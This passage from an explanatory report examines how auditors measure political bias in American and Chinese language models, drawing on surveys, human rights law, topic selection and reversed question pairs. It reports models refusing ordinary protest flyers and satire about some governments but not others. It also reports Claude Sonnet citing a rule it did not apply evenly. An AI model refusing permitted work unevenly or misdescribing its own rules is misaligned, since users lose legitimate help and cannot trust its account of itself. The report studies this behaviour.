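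All 20 models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese. On the World Values questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to the Chinese, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the researchers found no evidence that the models' origin changed the gap. Using Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly. Five models refused some of the World Values questions, such as the one about abortion, so the main comparison on that survey covers only the other 15.

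The difference came largely from a few subjects. The models and the Americans rated statements about caring for others much higher than the Chinese respondents did. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less so. The Chinese models' ratings for homosexuality were, if anything, slightly higher than the American models'.

Compared with Chinese public opinion, even Chinese models lean towards America. Their developers shouldn't necessarily correct this, because moving a model closer to the Chinese average would make it less accepting of gay people, which many auditors would call adding a bias. Auditors can use a survey to find out whose views a model resembles, but they still need a reason why it should resemble those views.

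A country's average answers can also represent its people poorly. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This difference was much too small to explain the models' American lean, but it shows how much people in one country can differ.

The World Values Survey lacks Chinese answers to questions on subjects such as security and political regimes, where an audit of political bias would need them most. Haslett and colleagues therefore measured personal morality more than politics, and a model that answers questions about divorce as Americans typically do can still repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Even if pollsters could ask the missing questions, people in a country that punishes dissent might not answer honestly.

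### International human rights law

Human rights treaties offer a standard that comes from many governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) applies such a standard to American and Chinese models. The Board is an independent body that reviews how Meta moderates content. The study relies mainly on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information. The UN committee that interprets the covenant considers it incompatible with laws that punish criticism of governments.

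The covenant binds only states, so the Board relies on UN guiding principles to cover companies. Under these principles, businesses should respect human rights even when a government demands otherwise. An auditor can turn this into a test for any country by checking whether a model criticises one leader as readily as another.

The choice of treaty can still favour one side. The United States has ratified this covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but hasn't ratified it. China has ratified the sister treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, which the United States has only signed. An audit based on the right to health care or housing might therefore seem as natural to the Chinese government as one based on free speech does to the US government. Using both treaties would make it harder for either government to say that the auditor had chosen the rights the other prefers.

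Applying the law also takes judgement. The Board had to decide which governments actively enforce restrictions on speech, and it used ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation, as a rough guide. Many disputes fall outside human rights law. For example, Article 19 protects a person who argues about the ownership of a reef in the South China Sea, but it can't be used to decide who owns the reef.

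### The average of other models

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Relative Bias*, avoid the need for an outside standard by comparing models with one another. In one version of their method, a judge model scores every answer from 1 for neutral or direct to 10 for strongly biased, evasive or censored. The relative bias of a model is

D = (1/N) × Σ |sᵢ − μᵢ|

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the model's score on question i, and μᵢ is the average score of the other models on that question. If a model scores 8 where the others average 3, that question contributes a distance of 5. A second version dispenses with the judge. It converts the text of each answer into a list of numbers and measures how far apart the lists are. A statistical test then checks whether the model stands out by more than the other models normally differ among themselves.

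They tried this on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects. DeepSeek R1 stood out when they used it through DeepSeek's own service, but not through a copy hosted by Amazon. No model stood out on a separate set of 100 questions about American politics.

The method is fast and can identify an unusual model before anyone has agreed on the right answers, but it can't detect a bias that all the models share. If no model stands out on American politics, they could all be fair, or they could all reflect the same American assumptions. The test's design made the second explanation more likely, since an OpenAI model wrote the questions and the judges came from OpenAI and Google. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their comparison models were Western and that using other models could have changed the result. The survey findings of Haslett and colleagues suggest that adding more Chinese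 models might not be enough, because those may share American values too.

The formula also leaves out the direction of the difference. If most models evade a question and score 8, a model that answers frankly and scores 3 is as far from the rest as an evasive model would be among frank ones. An auditor therefore has to read the answers before calling the outlier biased.

### When absolute and relative bias disagree

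Absolute bias is a lean measured against a fixed reference point, such as the neutral point of a scale. Relative bias is a lean measured against other models. A model can be biased in favour of someone by one measure and not by the other, as Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found in *Do language models favor their home countries?*

In March 2025, researchers asked four models to rate six leaders on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The models were a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok, DeepSeek and a model from the French company Mistral. The leaders were Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The scale ran from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable), with 3 as neutral. The researchers repeated the questions from 1,200 times for DeepSeek to 10,000 times for Mistral.

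All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy positively overall, and Putin and Trump negatively. Three of them also rated Xi negatively. DeepSeek rated him positively, though slightly below neutral on his human rights record. Its ratings of Xi were significantly higher than those of the other three models, but it consistently rated Macron higher than Xi.

An auditor's finding can depend on the measure chosen. In an invented example, DeepSeek rates Xi 3.4 and Macron 3.9, where 3 is neutral, while the other models rate Xi 2.3 on average. DeepSeek's score for Xi is 0.4 above neutral and 1.1 above the other models' average, but 0.5 below its score for Macron. An auditor could truthfully report either that DeepSeek favours China's leader or that it prefers France's. Chang and colleagues call comparisons within one model, such as Xi with Macron, "absolute bias" and comparisons across models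 "relative bias".

The absolute rating shows what DeepSeek's users will read about Xi. Finding out whether DeepSeek's Chinese origin makes a difference requires comparing it with other models, which removes some of what all models have in common. But that comparison doesn't show whether DeepSeek is too kind to Xi or the others are too harsh. Western auditors usually treat their own models as normal, so they are likely to report that DeepSeek is too kind.

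The results for other countries don't fit a simple pattern of national loyalty. Mistral's model did not rate Macron higher than the others did, and the American models rated Biden favourably and Trump unfavourably. When the researchers asked about places instead of leaders, DeepSeek gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan, neither of which Beijing favours.

In a second experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to view a leader, then asked whether they agreed with false claims about that leader. The more favourable the assigned view, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as that Putin rides bears. The effect on hostile falsehoods was weaker, and DeepSeek's rejection of those about Xi and Macron barely changed. This suggests that a view of a leader can affect what a model accepts as fact. But because the views were assigned, the experiment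 is weaker evidence that DeepSeek's usual opinion of Xi leads it to accept falsehoods. Some test items also mixed fact with opinion, such as one that combined the checkable claim that Zelenskyy was personally leading combat missions with the opinion that he was the "hero of our time".

The many repetitions make the ratings of these four models more precise, but only one of the models is Chinese, so the study can't show how Chinese models in general rate Xi.

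### Facts, values and the limits of neutrality

An auditor can use different reference points for different questions. On questions of fact, equal treatment means equal accuracy. The auditor can collect well-documented facts that embarrass each government, match them for difficulty and compare the error rates. The answers needn't be equally critical of both countries, because if one government has jailed more journalists, accurate answers will make it look worse.

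On questions of value, equal treatment means handling similar disputes in the same way, which an auditor can check without knowing the right answer. A model that sets out the arguments on both sides of independence for Taiwan should do the same for Puerto Rico, and a model that gives its own opinion on one should be willing to give it on the other.

Many questions combine fact and judgment. The answer to "Does China violate human rights?" depends on both what the government has done and which standard is used to judge it. An auditor can score those parts separately by checking the model's claims about events against the evidence and testing whether it applies the same standard to other countries.

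Fisher and colleagues tried sorting questions in this way. They wanted models to answer questions about voting procedures directly and to present several reasonable views on matters of political opinion. They also wanted direct answers, with no opposing side, to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave a direct answer to 65 percent of these, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69 percent. That makes Claude worse only if one regards those rights as settled, as the researchers do. They say that their choice of desired answers is subjective and that their questions centre on the United States.

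Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible because neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Staying silent isn't neutral either, since silence tends to help the stronger side. Developers also have to work with text and human feedback that already contain political views. But Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. These include refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, telling users about a model's bias, and having many models with different leanings on the market.

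Their "uniform neutrality" comes closest to a symmetric standard. It requires a model to treat similar requests alike, for instance by expressing a similar sentiment about Trump and Obama, but the model may still have opinions. This matters for the argument about impossibility because an auditor can check a model's consistency without first finding a perfectly neutral position. The auditor still needs to check the facts, since a model could be consistently wrong about both countries.

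Buyl and colleagues also think that complete neutrality may be impossible. According to Discover magazine, they say that readers should not take their results as an accusation that existing models are biased. They would rather have regulators require companies to disclose design choices that affect a model's ideology than try to enforce neutrality. They also draw on the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who wants opposing political views to compete openly instead of disappearing into a supposedly neutral consensus.

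Auditors can be open about their own choices too. In the Vals AI audit, Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A reader in Beijing or Nairobi can see whose perspective this is and allow for it, whereas most audits leave readers to guess. But openness doesn't make the standard symmetric. A true statement that matches Beijing's position still counts as a lean, and the definition has no equivalent for answers that favour Washington.

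### Whether unequal scrutiny can be justified

Some researchers argue that Chinese models deserve closer attention because Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content. Pan and Xu distinguish this from the biases that models can pick up from society without anyone intending it. In China, the government orders companies to censor and can fine them or shut them down if they don't. Cook likewise describes the distortions in Chinese models as the result of deliberate policy. The United States also sets political conditions for models, but these apply to what federal agencies buy, not to what the public may use.

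This is a good reason to look for censorship in Chinese models, but it doesn't show that the law caused any particular answer. Pan and Xu say their own study can't prove such a link. Auditors can apply the same reasoning equally by paying closer attention to models from any country that makes developers follow a political line.

Others worry about what a hostile state could do with a popular model. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, as quoted in Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), warned that DeepSeek could help Beijing spread a "distorted world view" among people in the West. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that democracies should be wary of AI that China subordinates to state ideology. Cook reports that when a researcher asked Alibaba's Qwen3 about China's international reputation, the model listed principles that included staying positive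 and avoiding criticism. For the United States, it said it should be "neutral and objective". If those were its real instructions, it had a built-in double standard. But the Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, so this needs to be checked against the model's actual answers.

Security is a legitimate reason for Estonia to test DeepSeek first, but security can't be a general measure of bias because each government has its own list of threats. Iran could use the same argument to test only American models.

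A different objection is that equal treatment can create a false balance. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) use "censorship bias" to describe the effect of training a model on text that a state has censored. The model may become less likely to express views that the censors prohibit and more likely to express those they allow. An account may dominate because the government has deleted its rivals. If an auditor treats that account as just as credible as one that people can openly dispute, the censor benefits. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn against "both-sidesism", which presents weak and strong claims as equally valid.

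The objection applies to an audit that demands equal praise or criticism for each country, but not to one that demands equal accuracy, because equal accuracy doesn't require giving a false account half the space. Censorship is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but auditors still have to judge the claim by the evidence. False claims can also spread in countries with open debate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government wrongly claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and many American newspapers repeated the claim.

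The simplest argument against unequal scrutiny is the one behind Hartford's complaint about CAISI, that applying a standard to only one side can't show a difference between the two. It can even make the less even-handed model look better. On the one-sided scale of *Analysis of LLM Bias*, a model that criticises both governments harshly would look biased, while one that criticises only China would look unbiased.

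Testing only foreign models can also hide bias in domestic ones. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ ...* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. An audit limited to Chinese companies would have missed this, even though it was designed to find Chinese influence. A bias towards Washington is even harder to find when nobody has written a question to test for it.

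One-sided tests may also fail to persuade people in the country whose models they criticise. This is plausible, but these audits did not test it. A comment under Cook's article illustrates the likely response, accusing Western governments of doing "exactly the same brainwashing". An auditor who had tested Western models by the same standard could answer that accusation with numbers.

Cook's recommendations suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. She thinks Chinese models pose a particular danger, but she wants regular independent audits to cover all models "regardless of origin". A government can spend more time on the models that worry it most and still judge every answer by the same rules. It can also test foreign models alone if it limits its conclusions to those models. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, from Reporters Without Borders (RSF), examines only Chinese chatbots.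 It focuses mainly on whether people in China can get reliable information, which can be assessed without testing an American model.

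## Choosing topics and countries

After deciding what to compare answers with, an auditor has to decide what to ask about. An American auditor of Chinese models is likely to think first of Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen Square, while a Chinese auditor of American models may think of Iraq, gun violence and Guantánamo Bay. Each would sincerely believe they had picked the obvious topics. But the two countries' models disagree far more on some topics than on others, so the choice of topics can largely determine the size of the gap between their answers, and can even determine which country's models look biased.

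### How the topics change the gap

The effect can be calculated from the results of Guey and colleagues, who give separate averages for seven topics on a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US). The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil.

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
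|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Belt and Road | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| Technology | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Trade | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Dollar and BRICS | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |

The overall gap is a weighted average:

G = Σ wₜ × gₜ

where wₜ is the share of questions on topic t and gₜ is the gap on that topic. With equal shares for all seven topics, G is 0.87. An auditor who asked only about the three sovereignty topics (Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea) would report 1.25, and one who asked only about trade and the dollar would report 0.26. That is nearly a fivefold difference, from the same models giving the same answers. Milder imbalances matter too. Four sovereignty questions for every economic one would give a gap of 1.05, while the opposite mix would give 0.46.

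Mostly the American models' scores change with the topic. They average +0.38 on the sovereignty topics and −0.71 on the economic ones, while the Chinese models stay close to −0.9 on both. An auditor who asked only about economics would therefore report that both countries' models lean towards China, while one who asked only about technology would find that Chinese models are neutral and American models lean towards the US.

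Guey and colleagues confirmed the pattern model by model. They subtracted each model's economic average from its sovereignty average, and all five American models had a larger difference than any of the five Chinese ones. Scores still varied a lot between models and topics. On Taiwan, DeepSeek scored −1.77, but Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM were almost exactly neutral. DeepSeek was the most pro-China model overall, yet it scored +0.64 on American restrictions on chip exports, mildly favoring the American position.

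A topic's name can also suggest a broader question than the one tested. Each of the seven topics consisted of a single proposition and its reverse. The Xinjiang topic was about whether US sanctions respond to real human rights concerns more than they intrude on China's domestic affairs, not about what has happened to the Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim minority who live there. The trade topic was about whether American tariffs protect economic security more than they disrupt global trade. An economist with no sympathy for Beijing could say no, but the answer would count as pro-China. This may partly explain why the American models scored below zero on trade.

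Auditors can check how much a result depends on any one topic by leaving out each topic in turn. The average gap falls to 0.76 without Taiwan and rises to 0.99 without the dollar, so no single topic accounts for the gap. But this check can't show which topics are missing from the list. All seven propositions concern China or US policy towards China, and none concerns a problem inside the United States. To find missing topics, auditors need a source other than their own sense of what matters.

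### Topics from the other country's news

Lim and Röttger chose issues that journalists had covered. They collected 13,374 articles, taking those about China from seven American news outlets, including Fox News and NPR, and those about the United States from a Chinese platform that gathers national and regional news. They used software to group similar articles, then picked 30 issues about each country from the groups.

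The researchers combined each of the 60 issues with 100 everyday writing requests, using three ways of framing the issue and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model. The table shows the percentage of texts that were mostly or wholly negative, averaged over the two models from each country.

| Issues and language | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| China, in English | 37 | 31 |
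| China, in Chinese | 25 | 13 |
| United States, in English | 14 | 19 |
| United States, in Chinese | 12 | 30 |

Each country's models were more critical of the other country than that country's own models were. In English, the difference was about 6 points on China and 5 on the United States. An auditor who used only the China half of the topic list would have found that Chinese models were less critical of China, but missed that American models were less critical of the United States. Individual models don't always fit this pattern. In English, DeepSeek-V3 wrote negatively about China-related issues slightly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did.

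Lim and Röttger measured how differently the two countries' models wrote about each issue, and a few issues again accounted for much of the difference. Two of the 30 China-related issues, the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet, made up about a third of the total difference. The models differed almost not at all on the space race between the two countries.

The list has equal numbers of issues from American and Chinese news, but the two halves cover different kinds of issues. Those from American news include Chinese cyber-espionage, surveillance abroad and the fentanyl trade. Those from Chinese news include gun violence and the US plan to annex Greenland, but also panda diplomacy, youth exchanges and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea. If a model writes positively about panda diplomacy, that reveals little about its bias for or against the United States, but the text still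 counts as positive on a US-related issue. Because the list is based on recent news, it omits the Tiananmen massacre and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Repetition in the press could also distort such a list. Tang (2026), in *Meta Oversight Board study*, reports that Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, advised AI developers not to treat thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. He was talking about training data, but an auditor who picks topics by counting articles runs the same risk. Lim and Röttger reduced it by making the final selection themselves, though this brought their own judgement back in.

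### Thousands of political figures

Auditors can also choose people instead of issues, and let a fixed rule do the choosing. Buyl and colleagues started from a database of about 89,000 notable people on Wikipedia. They kept people born after 1850 who were still alive in 1920 or later and who had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They then ranked them by a popularity score:

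score = ln(L) + ln(v) − ln(CV)

Here L is the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the person, v is the number of page views outside the English edition, and CV measures how much the views fluctuate over time. A person ranks high if readers of many languages look them up steadily. The researchers set a lower threshold for politicians than for, say, physicists, and included every social activist, diplomat and political scientist who met the earlier conditions. This left 3,991 people.

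Nineteen models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East described these people in whichever of the six languages they supported. The request was simply to "tell me about" the person, which resembles ordinary use and does not signal that anyone is looking for an opinion. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable the description's writer was to that person, from very negative to very positive.

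Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The great advantage of this design is that nobody had to choose Hong Kong as a topic beforehand. However, the two groups of models differed in both language and country of origin, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

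The largest regional difference in the study was between models from Arab countries and all the others, including those from the United States and China, although the Arab group had only two models. An auditor who tests only American and Chinese models can easily mistake the dispute between those countries for the world's main political division.

Choosing people by their fame on Wikipedia also introduces bias. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that their list has too many Western figures, especially Americans, and too few Africans. China blocks Wikipedia, so people on the mainland have less influence over what it covers. Requiring a summary in six languages also removes people who are controversial at home but unknown abroad, which may exclude some of a country's most sensitive subjects.

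### Criticising ten governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places, using the same requests for each place. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising those in power and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each place, the targets were a high office, a named person, a governing institution and the government as a whole. The researchers made every request five times.

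The models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the rate for China was 45 percent. DeepSeek's models do not explain the gap between restrictive and permissive places, since the eight American models alone averaged about 34 and 16 percent.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of requests about the restrictive places and none about the permissive ones. DeepSeek-R1's rates were almost the same, at 30 and 4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had a wider gap, at 59 and 16 percent. It wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping. When it refused to write one against Turkey's President Erdoğan, it claimed to follow a rule that applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", although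 it did not apply that rule to Trump.

Other American models showed no gap. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent for the permissive places and 24 percent for the restrictive ones. Fortune (2026) reported that models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic refused over twice as often when asked to criticise a government that restricts speech. That is roughly true of the average but not of every model these companies make.

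Testing a wide range of models and countries affected what the study could find. If the Oversight Board had asked only DeepSeek's models, and only about China, the refusals would have looked like a product of Chinese censorship. Censorship may still explain DeepSeek's refusals, but Chinese law does not explain an American model refusing to criticize the king of Thailand.

The gap concerns flyers and limericks rather than political questions in general. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for instance on whether to support a government, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries. They refused more than 90 percent of requests to justify or satirise violence, again with little difference between the groups. The Oversight Board also used only English and a small number of prompts, and it queried the models directly rather than through the companies' apps.

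Ten places is also a small sample for a claim about the effect of speech laws. The Oversight Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places, but the confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 27. Taiwan doesn't fit the explanation, because it protects free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Opus refused 82.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, against 47.5 percent for the other permissive places. Some models may be avoiding sovereignty disputes as well as criticism that local laws forbid.

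The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. Suzor, one of its members, goes further in *An Export We Don't Want*, calling it a "clear implication" that the models somehow reflect the speech restrictions of repressive countries. Another explanation is possible, because the flyer request placed the protest in the country concerned. Someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Thailand can go to prison, so a model might refuse because complying could endanger the user.

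The Oversight Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against the Chinese or Saudi government, but none of its prompts described a protest in Brisbane. Adding one would help show whether models refuse out of caution about the user's safety or deference to the government. Most models refused the limerick request, which mentioned no protest, less often than the flyer request. That fits the safety explanation but doesn't prove it, because most models also refused flyers more often than limericks for countries where protest is safe.

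Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts the findings and thinks they deserve serious attention. He contrasts them with a proposed policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission, which is concerned that AI companies might secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. He points out that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical.

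### Questions about third countries

Questions about a third country can reveal a lean that questions about China or the United States would miss. CEIAS tested how often Chinese models brought Beijing's positions into answers about other countries, and found that the rate depended heavily on the topic. Excluding answers about Taiwan, CEIAS flagged 551 of 5,760 answers in English, or just under 10 percent. When it asked about various countries' policies on Taiwan, the rate ranged from 42 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5 to 86 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. On political opposition, the rate was 69 percent for Kimi and 19 percent for DeepSeek.

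Questions about cuisine, geography and education produced ordinary answers. These questions are a useful control because they show that the models can describe Estonia well when the subject isn't political. They also lower the average bias, so an auditor can make the bias look larger or smaller by asking fewer or more of them. Reporting each topic separately, as CEIAS does, prevents this.

Taiwan was the exception even on harmless subjects. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". About 81 percent of the 160 answers about Taiwan contained significant official messaging. CEIAS left them out of its main figures because they would have distorted the results for the other 36 countries. It asked each question only once in each language and used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. Some hosts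 may add instructions, so the results may not hold for the same models run elsewhere.

Questions about third countries can also show whether a model favours its home country's allies and partners. In the Oversight Board's opinion questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers about the authorities 84 percent of the time for China, 67 percent for Cambodia (a close partner of Beijing) and 2 percent for Turkey. Grok 4 Fast gave favourable answers 49 percent of the time for Taiwan, but only 2 percent for Chile and 3 percent for the United States. Chile is also a democracy, so a general preference for democracies can't explain Grok's result, which may reflect American sympathy for Taiwan. These percentages are based on at most 60 answers each, and the Oversight Board warns against reading too much into them.

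An auditor could put the CEIAS questions to American models and look for phrases the US government often uses. If a model is asked how Indonesia views the South China Sea and answers by talking about the "rules-based international order", it may have substituted an American view for Indonesia's. The scorer would have to check whether Indonesian officials use the phrase themselves.

### America's own sore points

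A fair test of Chinese and American models needs subjects that embarrass each government. For China, auditors have a familiar list. A comparable list for the United States could start from the same kinds of dispute:

| Kind of dispute | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Status of a territory | Taiwan, Tibet | Puerto Rico, the naval base at Guantánamo Bay |
| Treatment of a minority | Uyghurs in Xinjiang | Boarding schools for Native American children |
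| Force against protesters | Tiananmen Square, 1989 | Kent State University, 1970 |
| Surveillance | Monitoring of the internet | Mass collection of phone records |
| Conduct abroad | The South China Sea | The invasion of Iraq, the embargo on Cuba |

The paired events are similar in kind but differ in scale. The Ohio National Guard killed four students at Kent State, whereas the Chinese army killed hundreds, possibly thousands, of people in Beijing. An auditor can still expect a model to state in both cases who fired, who died and what the government said afterwards.

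Some items on the American list would be poor tests of loyalty. President Biden formally apologised for the Native American boarding schools in 2024, so a model can condemn them without contradicting Washington. Beijing has made no such admission about Tiananmen. If the American half of a test contains only wrongs that the government has already admitted, American models will probably pass and the auditor will conclude that they have no national bias.

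The better counterparts to Taiwan and Xinjiang are policies that American governments of both parties have defended and many other countries reject. For example, the UN General Assembly has called year after year for an end to the embargo on Cuba, and the Cuban government considers the American base at Guantánamo Bay illegal.

Several studies have used parts of such a list. Lim and Röttger took issues from Chinese news, including American influence in Latin America, the US role in the Gaza war and the US military presence in Syria, but their list doesn't include Guantánamo or mass surveillance. The public figures in Buyl and colleagues' study include Edward Snowden, who revealed the phone-records programme.

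Lim and Röttger also describe earlier work by Di Zhou and Yinxian Zhang, who took a few hundred prompts from government human rights reports and put them to OpenAI's GPT models in English and Chinese. The models' answers were more lenient towards each country in its main language, and the inconsistency between languages was larger for China. Zhou and Zhang tested only one family of models, so they could not compare American models with Chinese ones, but government human rights reports are a good source of prompts for other auditors. The Chinese government and the US State Department publish reports on human rights in each other's countries, and each government is far more thorough about the other's failings than about its own. An auditor who draws equally on both sets of reports would still have to check their claims, since the reports are official narratives.

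## Wording the questions

Suppose a model tends to agree with whatever it reads. An auditor in Washington asks it whether China threatens peace in Asia, gets a yes, and reports that the model leans towards America. An auditor in Beijing asks whether the United States threatens peace in Asia, also gets a yes, and reports that it leans towards China. Both questions sound reasonable, but the model may have no position on either.

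### Agreement bias and reversed pairs

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers have known about it in people for decades, but it is less predictable in language models. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts, first offering two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and then asking for a yes or a no. In English, the yes-or-no form produced between 31 and 203 percent more negative answers. When Braun asked "Do you disagree?", so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five models still leaned towards "no". The bias seemed to be towards the word itself rather than towards agreeing or disagreeing. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

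Since the habit differs between models and languages, an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. A better remedy is a reversed pair, a statement and its opposite put to the same model. For Taiwan, Guey and colleagues used one statement that an American commitment to defend the island would help stability more than harm it, and another that it would harm stability more than help it.

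The model picks one of four answers, from "strongly agree" (+2) to "strongly disagree" (−2). The researchers then flip the sign wherever agreement would favour China, so that a positive score always means a pro-US answer. If a is the signed score for the first statement and r the signed score for its reverse, then

net lean = (a + r) / 2

swing = |a − r| / 2

The net lean is the part of the answer that survives the reversal, and the swing is the part that depends on the wording. Four invented models show how this works for Taiwan:

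| Model | "More help than harm" | "More harm than help" | a | r | Net lean | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | Agree | Agree | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always disagrees | Disagree | Disagree | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Holds the pro-US position | Agree | Disagree | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Leans towards China but likes to agree | Agree | Strongly agree | +1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

With only the first statement, the first, third and fourth models would look equally pro-American.

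The full study tested 11 models on 7 topics, each in 2 wordings and 2 languages, with 64 repeats, for a total of 19,712 answers. Each repeat put a randomly chosen introduction and ending around the statement, in case a trivial phrase affected the result.

Mistral Small, the one European model, agreed with most of the statements. Its average answer was +1.22 before the signs were flipped for pro-Chinese statements, but its net lean was only +0.05. Alibaba's Qwen disagreed more often than it agreed, with an average answer of −0.54, and had a net lean of −0.73 towards China. An auditor using only pro-American statements would have called Mistral strongly pro-American, and one using only pro-Chinese statements would have called it strongly pro-Chinese.

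Mistral plainly agrees more readily than Qwen, although Guey and colleagues describe the two models' agreement bias as identical because both have a swing of 0.22. In four of the seven topics the first statement favours the United States, and in the other three it favours China, so a habit of agreeing raises a in four topics and lowers it in three. Most of the effect cancels out in the overall swing. Even a model that strongly agreed with every statement would have a swing of only 2/7, or about 0.29. The flaw doesn't affect the net leans, and an auditor can avoid it by calculating the swing for each topic separately.

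### Results by country and language

The five Chinese models had an average net lean of −0.75, and all five leaned pro-China. The five American models averaged +0.12, with scores on both sides of zero. Guey and colleagues conclude that the two groups don't favor their own countries to a similar degree, because the lean is concentrated in the Chinese models.

Language mattered about as much as origin. All 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. The researchers also tried Portuguese, to check whether any language other than English had this effect, and found a shift of only 0.12. A habit of saying yes in Mandarin can't explain the result either, since the reversed pairs cancel it. The translations aren't perfect. The English statement on Xinjiang refers to "genuine" human rights concerns, while the Mandarin one omits "genuine". But that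 should make the pro-American statement easier to accept in Mandarin, so it can't account for a shift towards China.

The overall scores combine the two languages and hide a difference between them. Averaging the study's topic scores separately for each language gives roughly these figures:

| Models | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Five American | +0.47 | −0.23 |
| Five Chinese | −0.22 | −1.27 |
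| Mistral | +0.29 | −0.20 |

When the questions were asked in English, only DeepSeek leaned strongly towards China, at −0.90. The other four Chinese models were within 0.16 of zero, while four of the five American models scored at least +0.36, so most of the American models leaned further from zero than most of the Chinese ones. The one-sided pattern therefore comes from the Mandarin answers.

Five models from each country are enough to show that the groups differ, but not by how much. There are 252 ways to pick five models out of ten, and only two of them put the picked models in all of the top or all of the bottom places. If origin made no difference, a split this clean would happen less than 1 percent of the time. But the closest Chinese and American models, GLM and Gemini, were only 0.07 points apart, so one more model could have closed the gap. The 64 repeats make each model's score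 steadier but don't increase the number of models. Every developer except OpenAI, which had two, contributed just one model, so company size and training methods could explain part of the apparent effect of nationality.

In a larger sample, American and Chinese models do overlap. Ozerov ranks 25 models by pro-China lean, and three American ones (Laguna, Nemotron and Gemini 4 Argon) rank above Xiaomi's MiMo, though the top six are all Chinese.

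### Whether zero is neutral

Models can score near zero for quite different reasons. On Taiwan in English, Qwen took a side every time but averaged 0.00 because its answers to the two statements cancelled out. ByteDance's Seed averaged 0.02, but it often declined to take a side, which the scoring also counts as zero. Grok scored −0.07 overall, even though it scored +1.36 on Taiwan and −1.32 on alternatives to the dollar.

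Statistical tests can't settle the matter either. After Guey and colleagues corrected for testing 11 models, only four, all Chinese, had a net lean reliably different from zero. The other seven aren't necessarily neutral. GPT-4o-mini had a net lean of +0.52, but its scores varied so much between topics and languages that the lean could have been due to chance.

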